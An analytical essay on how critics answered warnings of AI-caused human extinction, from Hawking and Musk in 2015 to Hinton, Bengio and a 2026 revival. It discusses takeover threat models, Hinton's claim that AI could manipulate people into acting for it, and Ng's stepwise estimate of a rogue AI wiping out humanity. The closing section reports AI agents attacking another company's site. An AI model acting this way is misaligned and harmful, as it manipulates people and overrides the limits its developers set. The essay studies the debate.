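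The purest form of the complaint about harm came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington that gives an annual Luddite Award for the worst anti-technology idea. On 21 December 2015 it announced ten nominees, including the paper industry for opposing electronic labels, states that limited automatic number-plate readers, and "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". After a month of public voting, the alarmists won with 27 per cent of the vote.

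That figure is weak evidence of public opinion. The voters were people who came across the foundation's poll and chose to take part, and ITIF's announcement doesn't give the number of votes. Nearly three-quarters of them chose one of the other nine nominees. Newspapers also confused the result. *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* (Bolton, 2016) linked the award to a letter from the previous summer, in which more than a thousand people had asked for a ban on autonomous weapons, but ITIF had listed the campaigners for that ban as a separate nominee.

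Robert Atkinson, the foundation's president, said that Musk and Hawking were not Luddites but "pioneers of science and technology". He did not accuse them of ignorance, but he argued that frightened politicians and voters would support less research, which would mean fewer jobs and lower productivity. He found it ironic that Musk invested more in AI than almost anyone. Atkinson's argument depends on the public taking the two men seriously, whereas the outsider objection is a reason for the public not to. His argument also doesn't address whether the danger is real. If it were, some lost investment might be justified.

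### The outsider objection

Naam stated the outsider objection most plainly. He wrote that none of the three men was an AI researcher or had worked substantially with AI as far as he knew, and then asked what "actual AI researchers" thought. LeCun raised the same objection when people asked him what would stop a superintelligent machine from reprogramming itself to remove its safeguards. He replied that most of those asking were not AI researchers "or even computer scientists".

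1. Hawking, Musk and Gates do not work in AI.
2. People who do not work in a field are poor judges of where it is heading.
3. The people who do work in AI are not worried about superintelligence.
4. So the public should give the three men's warnings little weight.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is only that hearing Hawking call superintelligence dangerous should not make anyone much more worried than before. It does not follow that superintelligence is safe or impossible. Several critics went on to draw that stronger conclusion, which requires an argument about superintelligence itself.

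The first premise is true, with some qualification for Musk's investments and Gates's career in software. Whether the second is true depends on the question. If a famous physicist announced without explanation that a bridge was about to collapse, and the engineers who had inspected it said it was sound, drivers would be sensible to trust the engineers. The engineers know about bridges and have learned from past collapses, while the physicist has given no reasons that anyone could check.

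The case changes if the physicist publishes his calculations, because other people can then check them and his job title stops mattering. It also changes if he is passing on a report from one of the inspectors, because the warning then really comes from an insider. And it changes if the question is what the town should do after the bridge is gone, which bridge engineers have not studied either.

Hawking gave only a bare outline of an argument in his BBC interview, so it was reasonable for listeners to discount his warning because he was a cosmologist. The same goes for Gates, who mostly deferred to Musk. Musk's five-year forecast is harder to judge because he claimed to have seen things at DeepMind that outsiders had not. That would have been a reason to listen if anyone could have checked it, but no one could, and people at DeepMind did not back him up.

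But the objection that Hawking did not work in AI fails against the article in The Independent. The article gave reasons for its warning, and Hawking's co-authors included Russell, an AI researcher whose textbook many of the critics' own students were using.

The second premise also covers less than the critics needed. People who build AI systems know best how well those systems work, so Brooks was worth hearing on products that don't work. They know less about what the field will look like in thirty years, and their past forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated progress. Their daily work has even less to do with how a machine much cleverer than people would behave. In 2015 hardly anyone had studied that question professionally, and several of those who had were philosophers.

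Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote *Artificial Intelligence Policy* in 2017 to tell policymakers what they should and should not worry about. He said that nothing in the literature suggested that AI could model the full intelligence of even "a lower mammal". He argued that this explained why claims of a coming apocalypse came almost entirely from people like Musk, Hawking and Bostrom, who "possess no formal training in the field". The Irish Times quoted both remarks in *Sorry Elon Musk, the machines will not win*.

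Calo starts from the state of the technology, not from the warners' lack of training, and uses it to explain who does the warning. In his view, anyone who knew the field would know better. This argument is more careful than most of the others because whether it holds depends on the facts about AI. He also gives readers people to defer to, writing that prominent voices in AI had "convincingly challenged" Bostrom's thesis, as quoted by Slashdot, a technology discussion site.

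The word "almost" is the problem. By 2017 Russell had been warning in public for three years, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had ended his doctoral thesis by saying that careful preparation for superintelligent machines might avert disaster. Calo could answer that he was writing about a "pending" apocalypse and that neither man thought one was imminent. But the same defence would cover Hawking and, if Alexander's account is right, probably Bostrom, who expected human-level AI later than the average researcher did.

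Calo had no formal training in AI either, and he was not the only such critic. *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015), published in Fortune magazine, quoted five people to counter the warnings from Hawking, Musk and Gates. David Autor, an economist, discussed how many jobs machines could take, and Deborah Johnson, an ethicist, discussed who is responsible when a drone kills somebody. Neither quotation was about superintelligence. The other three, Jeff Hawkins, Eric Horvitz and Michael Littman, did work on intelligent machines, and Hawkins said there was no existential threat. If warnings are discounted because they come from people outside AI, the same test should apply to reassurances.

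Musk himself used the objection about expertise. In July 2017, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg called people who promoted doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited, as Slashdot reported in *Elon Musk Says Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of AI Is Limited* (2017). Neither man was an AI researcher, though both employed very good ones, who disagreed with each other.

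Kelly (2017), writing in Wired, criticised the warnings without disparaging the people who gave them. He called Hawking, Musk, Gates, Tegmark and the writer Sam Harris some of the smartest people alive, then listed five assumptions behind the fear of superhuman AI, all of which he said lacked evidence. One was that intelligence can grow without limit. Kelly may be wrong about that, but readers can judge his argument without knowing who he is.

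### Bengio as the critics' expert

To support their third premise, that people who work in AI are not worried, the critics turned to researchers, including Bengio. Sofge wrote that Bengio had more to say than the other three experts he consulted. He reported that Bengio, responding to Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, had talked about the present "without slamming the door on the future unknown". Even LeCun partly defended Musk, calling the comparison exaggerated but also misinterpreted. All four of Sofge's experts are listed as signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter.

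Popular Science ran an unattributed pull quote that researchers would be "baffled" if they could soon build machines with the intelligence of a mouse. The speaker was most likely Bengio, who said in 2012 that a mouse's brain was infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm and added "ask me again in 10 years", according to University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024). But comparisons with small animals were common in this debate, as Calo's reference to a lower mammal shows, so any of the four might have made the remark.

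A year later, MIT Technology Review interviewed Bengio for *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016). According to the line under the title, people who worry that we are on course to invent dangerously intelligent machines "are misunderstanding the state of computer science". Knight named Hawking and Musk in the introduction and promised that Bengio would put things in perspective.

Most of what Bengio said fits that description. He told Knight that some people were "grossly overestimating" the progress so far, and that he used to think the field should call itself artificial stupidity. When Knight asked about Musk's demon, Bengio replied that nobody had found a magical recipe, and blamed journalists and companies for liking stories in which somebody does. He said machines did improve themselves, but very slowly, in very specialised ways, and by working through millions of examples.

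Knight ended by asking whether it was still important to think now about the eventual consequences. "Absolutely," Bengio said. "We ought to be talking about these things." For the foreseeable future, he worried about bad military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs, and he wanted society to agree on a response rather than leave it to the law of the jungle.

The line under the title is fair to Bengio's view of how close the machines were, but not to his view of the people asking. He thought they had the timing wrong and were looking at the wrong danger first, but he did not think the subject was silly. Readers who saw only the top of the page would have taken him for another expert telling the public to calm down.

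On LessWrong, V_V (2016), in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, placed Bengio with Ng and LeCun among the researchers who were publicly sceptical that extinction-level AI was imminent. A commenter replied that Ng thought it useless to predict more than five years ahead, while LeCun and Bengio thought advanced AI was far off but approved of people working on long-term safety. Another commenter warned against putting researchers on anyone's "side".

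The most interesting reply came later from David Krueger, then a doctoral student in Bengio's laboratory, who went on to suggest the format of the Statement on AI Risk. Krueger wrote that he had discussed the issue with Bengio several times and that Bengio had "moved", as had LeCun and Ng. This account is second-hand, and Krueger had his own hopes about where their views would end up. If he was right, though, Bengio's 2023 warnings followed a gradual change of mind.

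Bengio had also told Knight that people still had to label the examples machines learned from, and that no machine could read a paragraph and answer any question about it as a person would. By the spring of 2023, language models that learned mostly from unlabelled text had gone a long way towards overcoming both limits. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that he first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some, then grew more and more impressed over a month or two. His reassurance in 2016 had depended on those limits, so it was bound to be temporary.

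### Alexander's list

Alexander's May 2015 post is the best-known answer from the time to the outsider objection. He began by complaining that when he first took an interest in AI risk, around 2007, people told him to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. After Gates, Hawking, Musk, Oxford philosophers and MIT cosmologists came forward, the response was that a few academics and businesspeople might believe it, but "never real experts in the field". He gave Sofge's article, Naam's post and a profile of Ng as examples, and accused the writers of quoting the same few researchers without looking for any who disagreed.

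Alexander's complaint is partly fair. Anyone who asked for respectable believers and then, on getting them, asked for specialists could fairly be accused of bad faith. But Alexander does not show that the same people made both demands, and each demand is a reasonable response to a different question. Hawking's support may be enough for someone deciding whether an idea is worth ten minutes' thought, but someone deciding whether it is true will ask for people who know more about the subject.

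Alexander then met the new demand with his own list. He limited it to much-cited full professors at good universities and respected scientists in industry. Both groups had to work in AI and have made several strong statements about a "near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". (The singularity is the point at which machines start to improve themselves faster than people can follow.) His twelve names were Russell, Legg, David McAllester, Hans Moravec, Steve Omohundro, Murray Shanahan, Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Richard Sutton and Andrew Davison, and from an earlier generation Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

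Some researchers on the list expressed strong concern. McAllester called self-improving machines "an incredibly dangerous scenario". Sutton, co-author of the main textbook on reinforcement learning, expected that we would not control human-level systems. Russell wrote that senior people who had never shown concern in public were telling him privately that the field should take the issue very seriously.

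Alexander's "and/or" criterion included people who expected superintelligence without fearing it. Moravec looked forward to robots as humanity's heirs. In the passage Alexander chose, Hutter described a society of competing programs without asking anyone to prevent it. Alexander relied on publishers' descriptions of Moravec's and Shanahan's books. Perhaps half of the twelve were warning of a danger as Hawking was.

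Whether Alexander's list answers the outsider objection depends on how strongly the critic states the third premise. Sofge wrote that "genuine" AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, and Calo would later write that nearly all the alarm came from people without training. A few good counter-examples, or even Russell alone, are enough to refute the claim that no expert is worried. The list can't refute the weaker claim that most experts are not worried, because Alexander chose people who held a certain view, and so their number doesn't show how common the view was. His twelve names, including two men who had died, are consistent with Popular Science's article on the open letter, which had already conceded that some AI researchers were "extremely concerned" about superintelligence but called them an extreme minority.

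Naam's list has the same defect, because he too quoted the researchers who suited him. On numbers alone, then, Alexander matched one list of names with another. An economist wrote on Econlib that his own field has a long list of experts on each side of the minimum wage debate because economists don't know who is right. If the same was true of AI and human survival, he was "very worried". His worry is reasonable, since ignorance is little comfort when the stakes are this high. But people can usually compile two such lists even when a question is nearly settled, so the existence of both doesn't show that a field is evenly split.

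One of Alexander's readers also suggested that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, just as people who hope for life on Mars are more likely to become astrophysicists. Alexander replied that he would accept this from anyone who was not also dismissing non-researchers as ignorant. A person who calls the insiders biased and the outsiders ignorant, he said, has "ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another commenter pointed out that both could be true. In that case, reputation can't settle the question and the arguments have to be judged on their merits, which also weakens the objection that the warners were outsiders.

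The critics' experts could also be suspected of self-interest. In 2015 LeCun worked for Facebook, Ng for Baidu, Horvitz for Microsoft and Suleyman for Google, and a public panic about AI could have cost all four companies money. The objection therefore applied to them at least as much as to Hawking. Alexander also had help, and thanked people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute for suggestions.

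The more valuable part of his post comes after the list, where he argues that the two sides disagreed little. He wrote that both thought a couple of bright people should start work on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban AI research, with the believers stressing the first point and the sceptics the second. LeCun had said that even if the risk was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it", and he wanted ethics panels like the ones biologists had set up before genetic engineering was widespread. Fortune presented Horvitz as someone who did not think people would lose control of AI, but he had also told the American broadcaster NPR that the stakes justified some work even if the chance of disaster was low.

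Alexander was largely right about 2015, when the open letter asked only for research. He acknowledged one serious disagreement, over whether there would be time to deal with the problem once it appeared. The agreement also rested on the view, which he wholeheartedly endorsed, that anyone who demanded a ban on AI research was "an idiot". Eight years later, Russell, who was first on Alexander's list, and Bengio both signed a letter demanding that laboratories stop training their most powerful systems.

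These writers had all chosen whom to quote, so none of them could say how many researchers shared the fears of 2014. Finding out meant picking researchers without knowing their answers in advance. Etzioni tried this with a short survey in 2016, and Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, promptly disputed his reading of the results.

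## How critics answered Hinton and Bengio

In 2015 *Popular Science* answered Gates by pointing out that AI researchers knew better than he did. Nobody could say that of Hinton, and when he signed the Statement on AI Risk in May 2023, the magazine ran its report under the headline "Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype." The suspicion had shifted from the warners' expertise to their possible commercial motives.

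Some critics said that Hinton and Bengio were wrong about the technology. Others made the interest objection, or the distraction objection that the warnings drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. A few kept a narrower form of the outsider objection, arguing that knowing how to build neural networks does not make a person good at predicting their effects on the world. Several critics held more than one of these views, and some had worked with Hinton or Bengio.

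### Wrong about the machines

LeCun had the best standing to disagree, because he had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. He told MIT Technology Review that fear of an AI takeover was "preposterously ridiculous", a remark repeated in the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). In October, according to VentureBeat, he said that the worried technology leaders were wrong to think that superhuman AI was just around the corner and that it would have all the characteristics of current language models.

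If LeCun is right about the second point, ChatGPT's failings are a poor guide to the systems that might one day be dangerous, and Bengio's examples are much less persuasive. But the same point makes it harder to reassure people, because nobody can inspect a kind of system that does not exist yet to find out whether it is safe or dangerous.

Bengio and LeCun disagreed less about timing than this suggests. According to Business Insider, Bengio said that LeCun had accepted that human-level AI was plausible within "a few years to a few decades", and that he himself completely agreed with that range. Bengio concluded that there was too much uncertainty and that the stakes were too high, but LeCun did not. They disagreed mainly about how hard such machines would be to control, and what to do while nobody knew.

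Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere and had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer (the design behind ChatGPT), complained of fearmongering that relied on "extraordinary leaps of imagination and reasoning", as O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*. His example was the idea that language models would somehow get access to nuclear weapons and launch them. Hinton had described a different danger that day. He thought that machines unable to pull levers themselves could "get us to pull levers" by manipulating people. Like many critics in 2015, Gomez answered one of the weaker versions of the warning.

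Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes her and sets out Bostrom's opposing view that a system may know exactly what people value and still pursue a goal its makers mistakenly gave it. In the quoted passage, Mitchell asserts her view without arguing for it.

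Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), a philosopher, a software developer and a computer scientist, published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* on the same day as the Statement on AI Risk, in answer to it. They argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology, and that a "rogue human" with AI's help could probably do anything a rogue AI might do, and do it sooner. Bengio would not have objected to much of that, since his own simplest case is one genocidal person giving instructions to an AI. They differed over the remedy, because the three critics thought that rules against future rogue systems would strengthen the companies already in charge.

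Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had criticised neural networks for years, rejected Hinton's claim that they understand the world. But he wrote in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* that he and Hinton were "both really, deeply worried about AI". Marcus's concerns at the time included misinformation produced by language models.

### Fear as a business strategy

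The interest objection became a public quarrel at the end of October 2023. Ng told The Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI (models published for anyone to run and alter), "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage the open-source community. Business Insider reported the remarks in *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). Its first report, *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023), described Ng as accusing the companies of "lying". That word was probably the reporters' and not his, and LeCun said that he hadn't used it either.

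Hinton replied on X that Ng was calling the idea of extinction from AI a big-tech conspiracy. He wrote that one datapoint did not fit this claim: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat."

Hinton's resignation from Google is a good answer to anyone who thinks he was warning about AI on the company's behalf. It is not much of an answer to Ng, whose criticism was about companies, because a company can exploit a sincere warning at least as easily as an insincere one. LeCun made this point directly to Hinton, writing that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their businesses by banning open research and open models. LeCun thought that a small number of companies would end up controlling AI. His argument doesn't require anyone to be dishonest, so Hinton's resignation doesn't refute it.

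A proper reply has to address whether licences for large models would entrench the biggest firms, and whether that would be worse than letting anyone have a dangerous model. Hinton's best-known reply was a joke, which appears in the title of Benzinga's *Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too*. The comparison works only if a powerful model is like a bomb, which LeCun denies.

Ng pointed to companies' incentives but offered no documents showing that any company had exaggerated on purpose. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that exaggerating the danger would make sense as a strategy. Tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products, and a company that frightens politicians may get much more regulation than it wanted. When California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 on catastrophic risks from the largest models, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it.

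Ng's later version is more plausible because it does not depend on legislation. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in his newsletter The Batch for Halloween 2024, he wrote that some entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors, since a product that could destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". He added that people who make mild warnings get attention and praise, become more alarmist, and then feel obliged to stay consistent. After listing these motives, he said that it is hard to guess why any one person acts as they do and that he would rather stick to the issues.

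The critics had financial interests too. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave its models away and stood to lose if that were restricted. Ng ran a fund that invested in AI companies, and Gomez sold language models. According to O'Brien, Hinton had invested in Gomez's company, so his warnings, if anything, went against his own financial interest.

Others applied the objection to academics and charities. DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute, argued in its reply to the pause letter that decisions about AI should not be left to academics "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". Kyunghyun Cho, a New York University researcher who had worked under Bengio, disliked the role of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use money and careers to do the most good and has taken a strong interest in AI risk. VentureBeat's interview with him, *Top AI researcher dismisses AI extinction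 fears, challenges 'hero scientist' narrative*, notes that the Center for AI Safety said it got over 90 per cent of its funding from one foundation close to that movement. The money helps explain why the public heard the warning so often, but it is not evidence for or against the warning itself.

### What the warnings crowd out

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote the DAIR reply. In 2021 they had published the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the harms of large language models. The pause letter cited that paper in support, and all four rejected the letter within days. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

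They listed specific harms: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for their products' output. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks, but thought talk of "powerful digital minds" shifted responsibility from companies to machines. They were also dismayed at how many computing professionals had signed, which suggests they expected those names to carry weight.

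Hinton's departure from Google made the complaint more personal. Mitchell had helped lead Google's AI ethics team until the company forced her out, soon after it forced out Gebru in 2020. She told O'Brien she was upset that Hinton hadn't spoken up during his decade in a position of power there, and that he was now "skipping over" discrimination, hate language and nonconsensual pornography to worry about something further off. When a CNN interviewer put a similar point to Hinton that week, he said that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company, and that the earlier critics' concerns were not as existentially serious as his.

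Mitchell attacked Hinton's trustworthiness without accusing him of greed. In her account, he had warned the public about one danger and kept quiet about others. His resignation helped answer the interest objection, but here it counted against him because he had waited until he was 75 to resign.

Bender answered the Statement on AI Risk by tweeting that when "the AI bros" shout about a monster to distract people from data theft and wasted energy, everyone should act like Scooby-Doo and remove their mask. Goudarzi (2023) quoted her in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Cho said that talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room". He had read the transcript of a Senate hearing on AI and found no proposal for dealing with AI's present harms or spreading its present benefits. In June the editors of Nature asked people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday "when AI poses risks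 today".

The distraction objection could hold even if Hinton is right about the next thirty years, because his warnings could take up time that legislators need for this year's problems. His expertise doesn't answer the objection, since Gebru and Mitchell knew at least as much as he did about the harms they described.

The warners answered that people can worry about two things at once. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, said it was "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'". Bengio told the journalist Garrison Lovely that the choice between AI ethics and AI safety was a false one. He had himself spoken for years about lost jobs, automated weapons and biased data. In 2023 Hinton's own list of dangers included bias, joblessness, fake news and "battle robots", according to CP24's *AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says the world is heeding warnings*.

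*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, relies on the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to give extinction some attention, but the editors were arguing about how much, which the principle doesn't settle.

### Testing the distraction objection

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all in the United States except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

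They divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening passages: one group's were about AI as an existential threat, another's about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's about benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how significant they would be.

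The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. All the groups in the third experiment still thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The evidence was mixed on whether existential warnings distract people from immediate harms, as Gebru and Bender feared. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and when they corrected for testing so many, the result just missed statistical significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, the rating rose by 0.11 points, a difference that could easily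 be chance. A rough calculation from that experiment's published p-value suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

The larger experiment deserves more weight, partly because each person rated every statement instead of one of each kind. The paper's title is therefore a little too firm. The wording is better in the results section, where the two researchers report finding no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

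The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes ordinary people less concerned about bias or fake news. They are weaker evidence on the critics' main complaints, because Cho was talking about a Senate hearing and Ng about regulators' limited time. A survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk highly, but a committee with one afternoon has to choose which to discuss. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't vary who gave the warning, so their results can't show whether Hinton's name distracts people more than Hawking's would.

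Swoboda and colleagues find little distraction in institutions either. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order of 2023 covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also think critics have confused the causes, because the release of ChatGPT would by itself explain both the surge in investment and the talk of extinction. Their evidence is a handful of examples, and one of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. A review of research on people who treat AI as human-like, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), still calls the question contested and treats the effect on agendas, funding and regulators as open. It sets Hoes and Gilardi's result beside an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI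 obscure documented harms.

### Hero scientists

Cho gave the most thoughtful version of the narrower outsider objection. He had studied under or worked with Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, and said he respected all three immensely. But he objected to the way the press and the organisers of open letters presented Hinton and Bengio as "hero scientists", when thousands of people had built modern AI over decades. He thought it was no accident that the open letters always listed the two men first, and he called the effect harmful.

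Cho argued that a warning of extinction combines a judgment of how likely each possible future is with a judgment of how bad it would be, and that neither is "like the hard sciences" because both are partly subjective. He included himself in this criticism. He rarely told people his own view of AI risk because he knew that his authority was "not well-calibrated", meaning that people would trust his forecast more than his record as a forecaster deserved.

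Hinton has a poor record on this kind of question. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do the job better within five years, or perhaps ten. Programs did become good at reading scans, much as he expected, but American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025. But his long faith in neural networks proved right, so his judgment of the technology itself deserves respect.

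The objection applies equally to people who offer reassurance. LeCun and Ng have no better record on social forecasts than Hinton, and Cho's argument gives no reason to believe them instead. Swoboda and colleagues observe that Hinton and LeCun assess the risk so differently that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a prize for the same body of work but split two against one on whether AI might kill everybody, so the knowledge that won them the prize evidently doesn't settle the question.

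Hinton tried to use this disagreement as an argument in November 2023, when he, LeCun, Ng and Tegmark spent a weekend debating on X. He wrote that LeCun, who thought the risk of a takeover was tiny, must be giving a great deal of weight to his own opinion and hardly any to those of equally qualified experts. This is a fair point, but by the same reasoning Hinton should give LeCun's opinion some weight. Marcus, who reported the exchange in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, thought the main issues were whether deep learning understands anything and how to regulate AI.

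Signatures can also make a group look more united than it is. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the Statement on AI Risk. Two days after its release, he explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he worried about catastrophes but expected to see new dangers coming long before they arrived. He quoted the roboticist Brooks's joke that people would meet grumpy and annoying machines well before belligerent ones. Schneier ended by telling himself to learn not to sign group statements.

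### Critics who answered both sets of warnings

A few critics responded both to Hawking, Musk and Gates and, eight years later, to Hinton and Bengio. Comparing each critic's two responses is the closest the written record comes to isolating the effect of the messenger. Other things also changed, above all the technology, and the people issuing warnings in 2023 were asking for more.

Ng's answers changed the most. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A week after the Statement on AI Risk, he wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. But he noted that scientists he respected, including Bengio and Hinton, had signed the statement. The new fears felt to him like those Musk, Gates and Hawking had raised about ten years before, though more intense and with "buy-in from prominent scientists".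 He felt an ethical responsibility to keep an open mind, especially because of his "high regard" for some of the people who believed in the risk.

Critics rarely say so plainly that the messenger made a difference. Ng asked readers to suggest people he should talk to, and that month he talked to Hinton. The two agreed that AI researchers should try to reach a consensus, as climate scientists had. Hinton said that as long as opinions were so diverse, others could easily pick whichever suited them, according to Analytics India Magazine.

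Ng reported back in October, in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. People worried about AI had told him that terrorists might use it to make a biological weapon, or that an AI might wipe out humans without noticing, as humans have wiped out other species. He found these arguments "frustratingly vague" and thought they came down to "it could happen". He said he couldn't disprove that, just as he couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't bring hostile aliens. Ng had listened to the argument out of respect for Hinton and Bengio, but it didn't change his conclusion.

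In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, written for a US Senate forum later that year, Ng tried to be more precise than "it could happen" by breaking an AI takeover into steps and estimating the likelihood of each over the next hundred years.

1. A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
2. The other leading systems fail to notice it and stop it: less than 1 in 100.
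3. The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone: less than 1 in 100.

Multiplied together, these come to 1 in 10 million. At that rate, he wrote, one would expect AI to cause human extinction about once in a billion years.

This is a much better argument than the one about Mars, because anyone who disagrees can say which number is wrong. But the result depends heavily on the inputs. If each figure should be ten times higher, the answer becomes 1 in 10,000. The steps may also be connected. If one system went rogue because of a flaw in a training method that every company used, the others might well have the same flaw and be no help in stopping it, which would make the second figure far too low. And the calculation covers only one route to disaster, so the chances of others have to be added. Ng called it hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but still concluded that the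 risk was "vanishingly small".

LeCun's language got harsher. In 2015 he could dismiss most of the people who asked about runaway machines as outsiders, though he agreed that the risk deserved some thought. By 2023 his opponents were his fellow Turing Award winners, Hinton and Bengio, and TIME's *Yann LeCun* reports that he compared existential fears to those of an "apocalyptic cult".

Yet LeCun debated far more than before. In June 2023 he took part in the Munk Debate, a public debate in Canada on whether AI research posed an existential threat. The Hub (2023) interviewed him and the other three speakers, Melanie Mitchell, Bengio and Tegmark. In October he asked experts on Facebook to speak up if they did not believe AI would cause extinction, and Bengio argued with him in the comments, as The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is* described. A few weeks later LeCun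 said he thought some technology leaders were "genuinely worried", and posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio to show that people could disagree about important things and stay friends.

LeCun's harsher tone may have had more to do with what the warners wanted than with who they were. He had supported the call for research in 2015, but in 2023 people were discussing licences that could have stopped Meta from publishing its models.

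Etzioni's view hardly changed. In 2015 he said that the public confused intelligence with autonomy, and in June 2023 he told The New York Times that "hypothetical" was a polite word for what he thought of talk of existential risk.

ITIF changed even less, because Atkinson's earlier complaint that fear would hold back research and growth applied no matter who spread the fear. In May 2023 the foundation's Center for Data Innovation published a report that described worries about generative AI as one more in a series of panics over new technology and advised regulators to be cautious.

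Of the four, only Ng said that the new messengers had affected him, and they affected his willingness to listen, not his verdict. This small sample is biased towards people who did not change their minds, because anyone who was persuaded stopped being a critic. The clearest example is Bengio, whom journalists had used in 2015 and 2016 to calm readers. He attributed his change of mind to ChatGPT, not to another scientist.

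### The critics in 2026

The argument started again in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman then called for slower development. Ng told Bloomberg TV that he was "quite dismayed" and that the warnings were "much more science fiction than science". He called them a "wave of PR", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings 'More Science Fiction Than Science'*. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, pointed out that Ng had told the Senate forum the same in 2023.

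In a speech in New Delhi a few weeks later, Ng said businesses had three motives for stoking fear: publicity, investors' money, and laws that would hurt rivals who give models away (NDTV Profit, *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make*, 2026). These motives fit Amodei and Altman, who run companies, better than they fit Coxon, who had quit his job at one, as Hinton had in 2023.

Ng also had to respond to an event with no equivalent in 2023. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Ng called this a set of "engineering problems to be solved" and said that blaming a rogue AI is like blaming a hammer for a dent in the wall. He compared AI to aircraft, which nobody controls perfectly but engineers have made steadily safer.

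The comparison with aircraft may turn out to be right, but the attack is hard to reconcile with his 2023 estimate. He had justified his first figure partly by saying that advanced systems already knew that people wanted them to obey the law and do no harm. Attacking a website is very different from planning to wipe out humanity, and the attack did not test whether rival systems would stop a rogue one. But agents built by a leading company had attacked another company, which weakens his reason and should raise his first figure.

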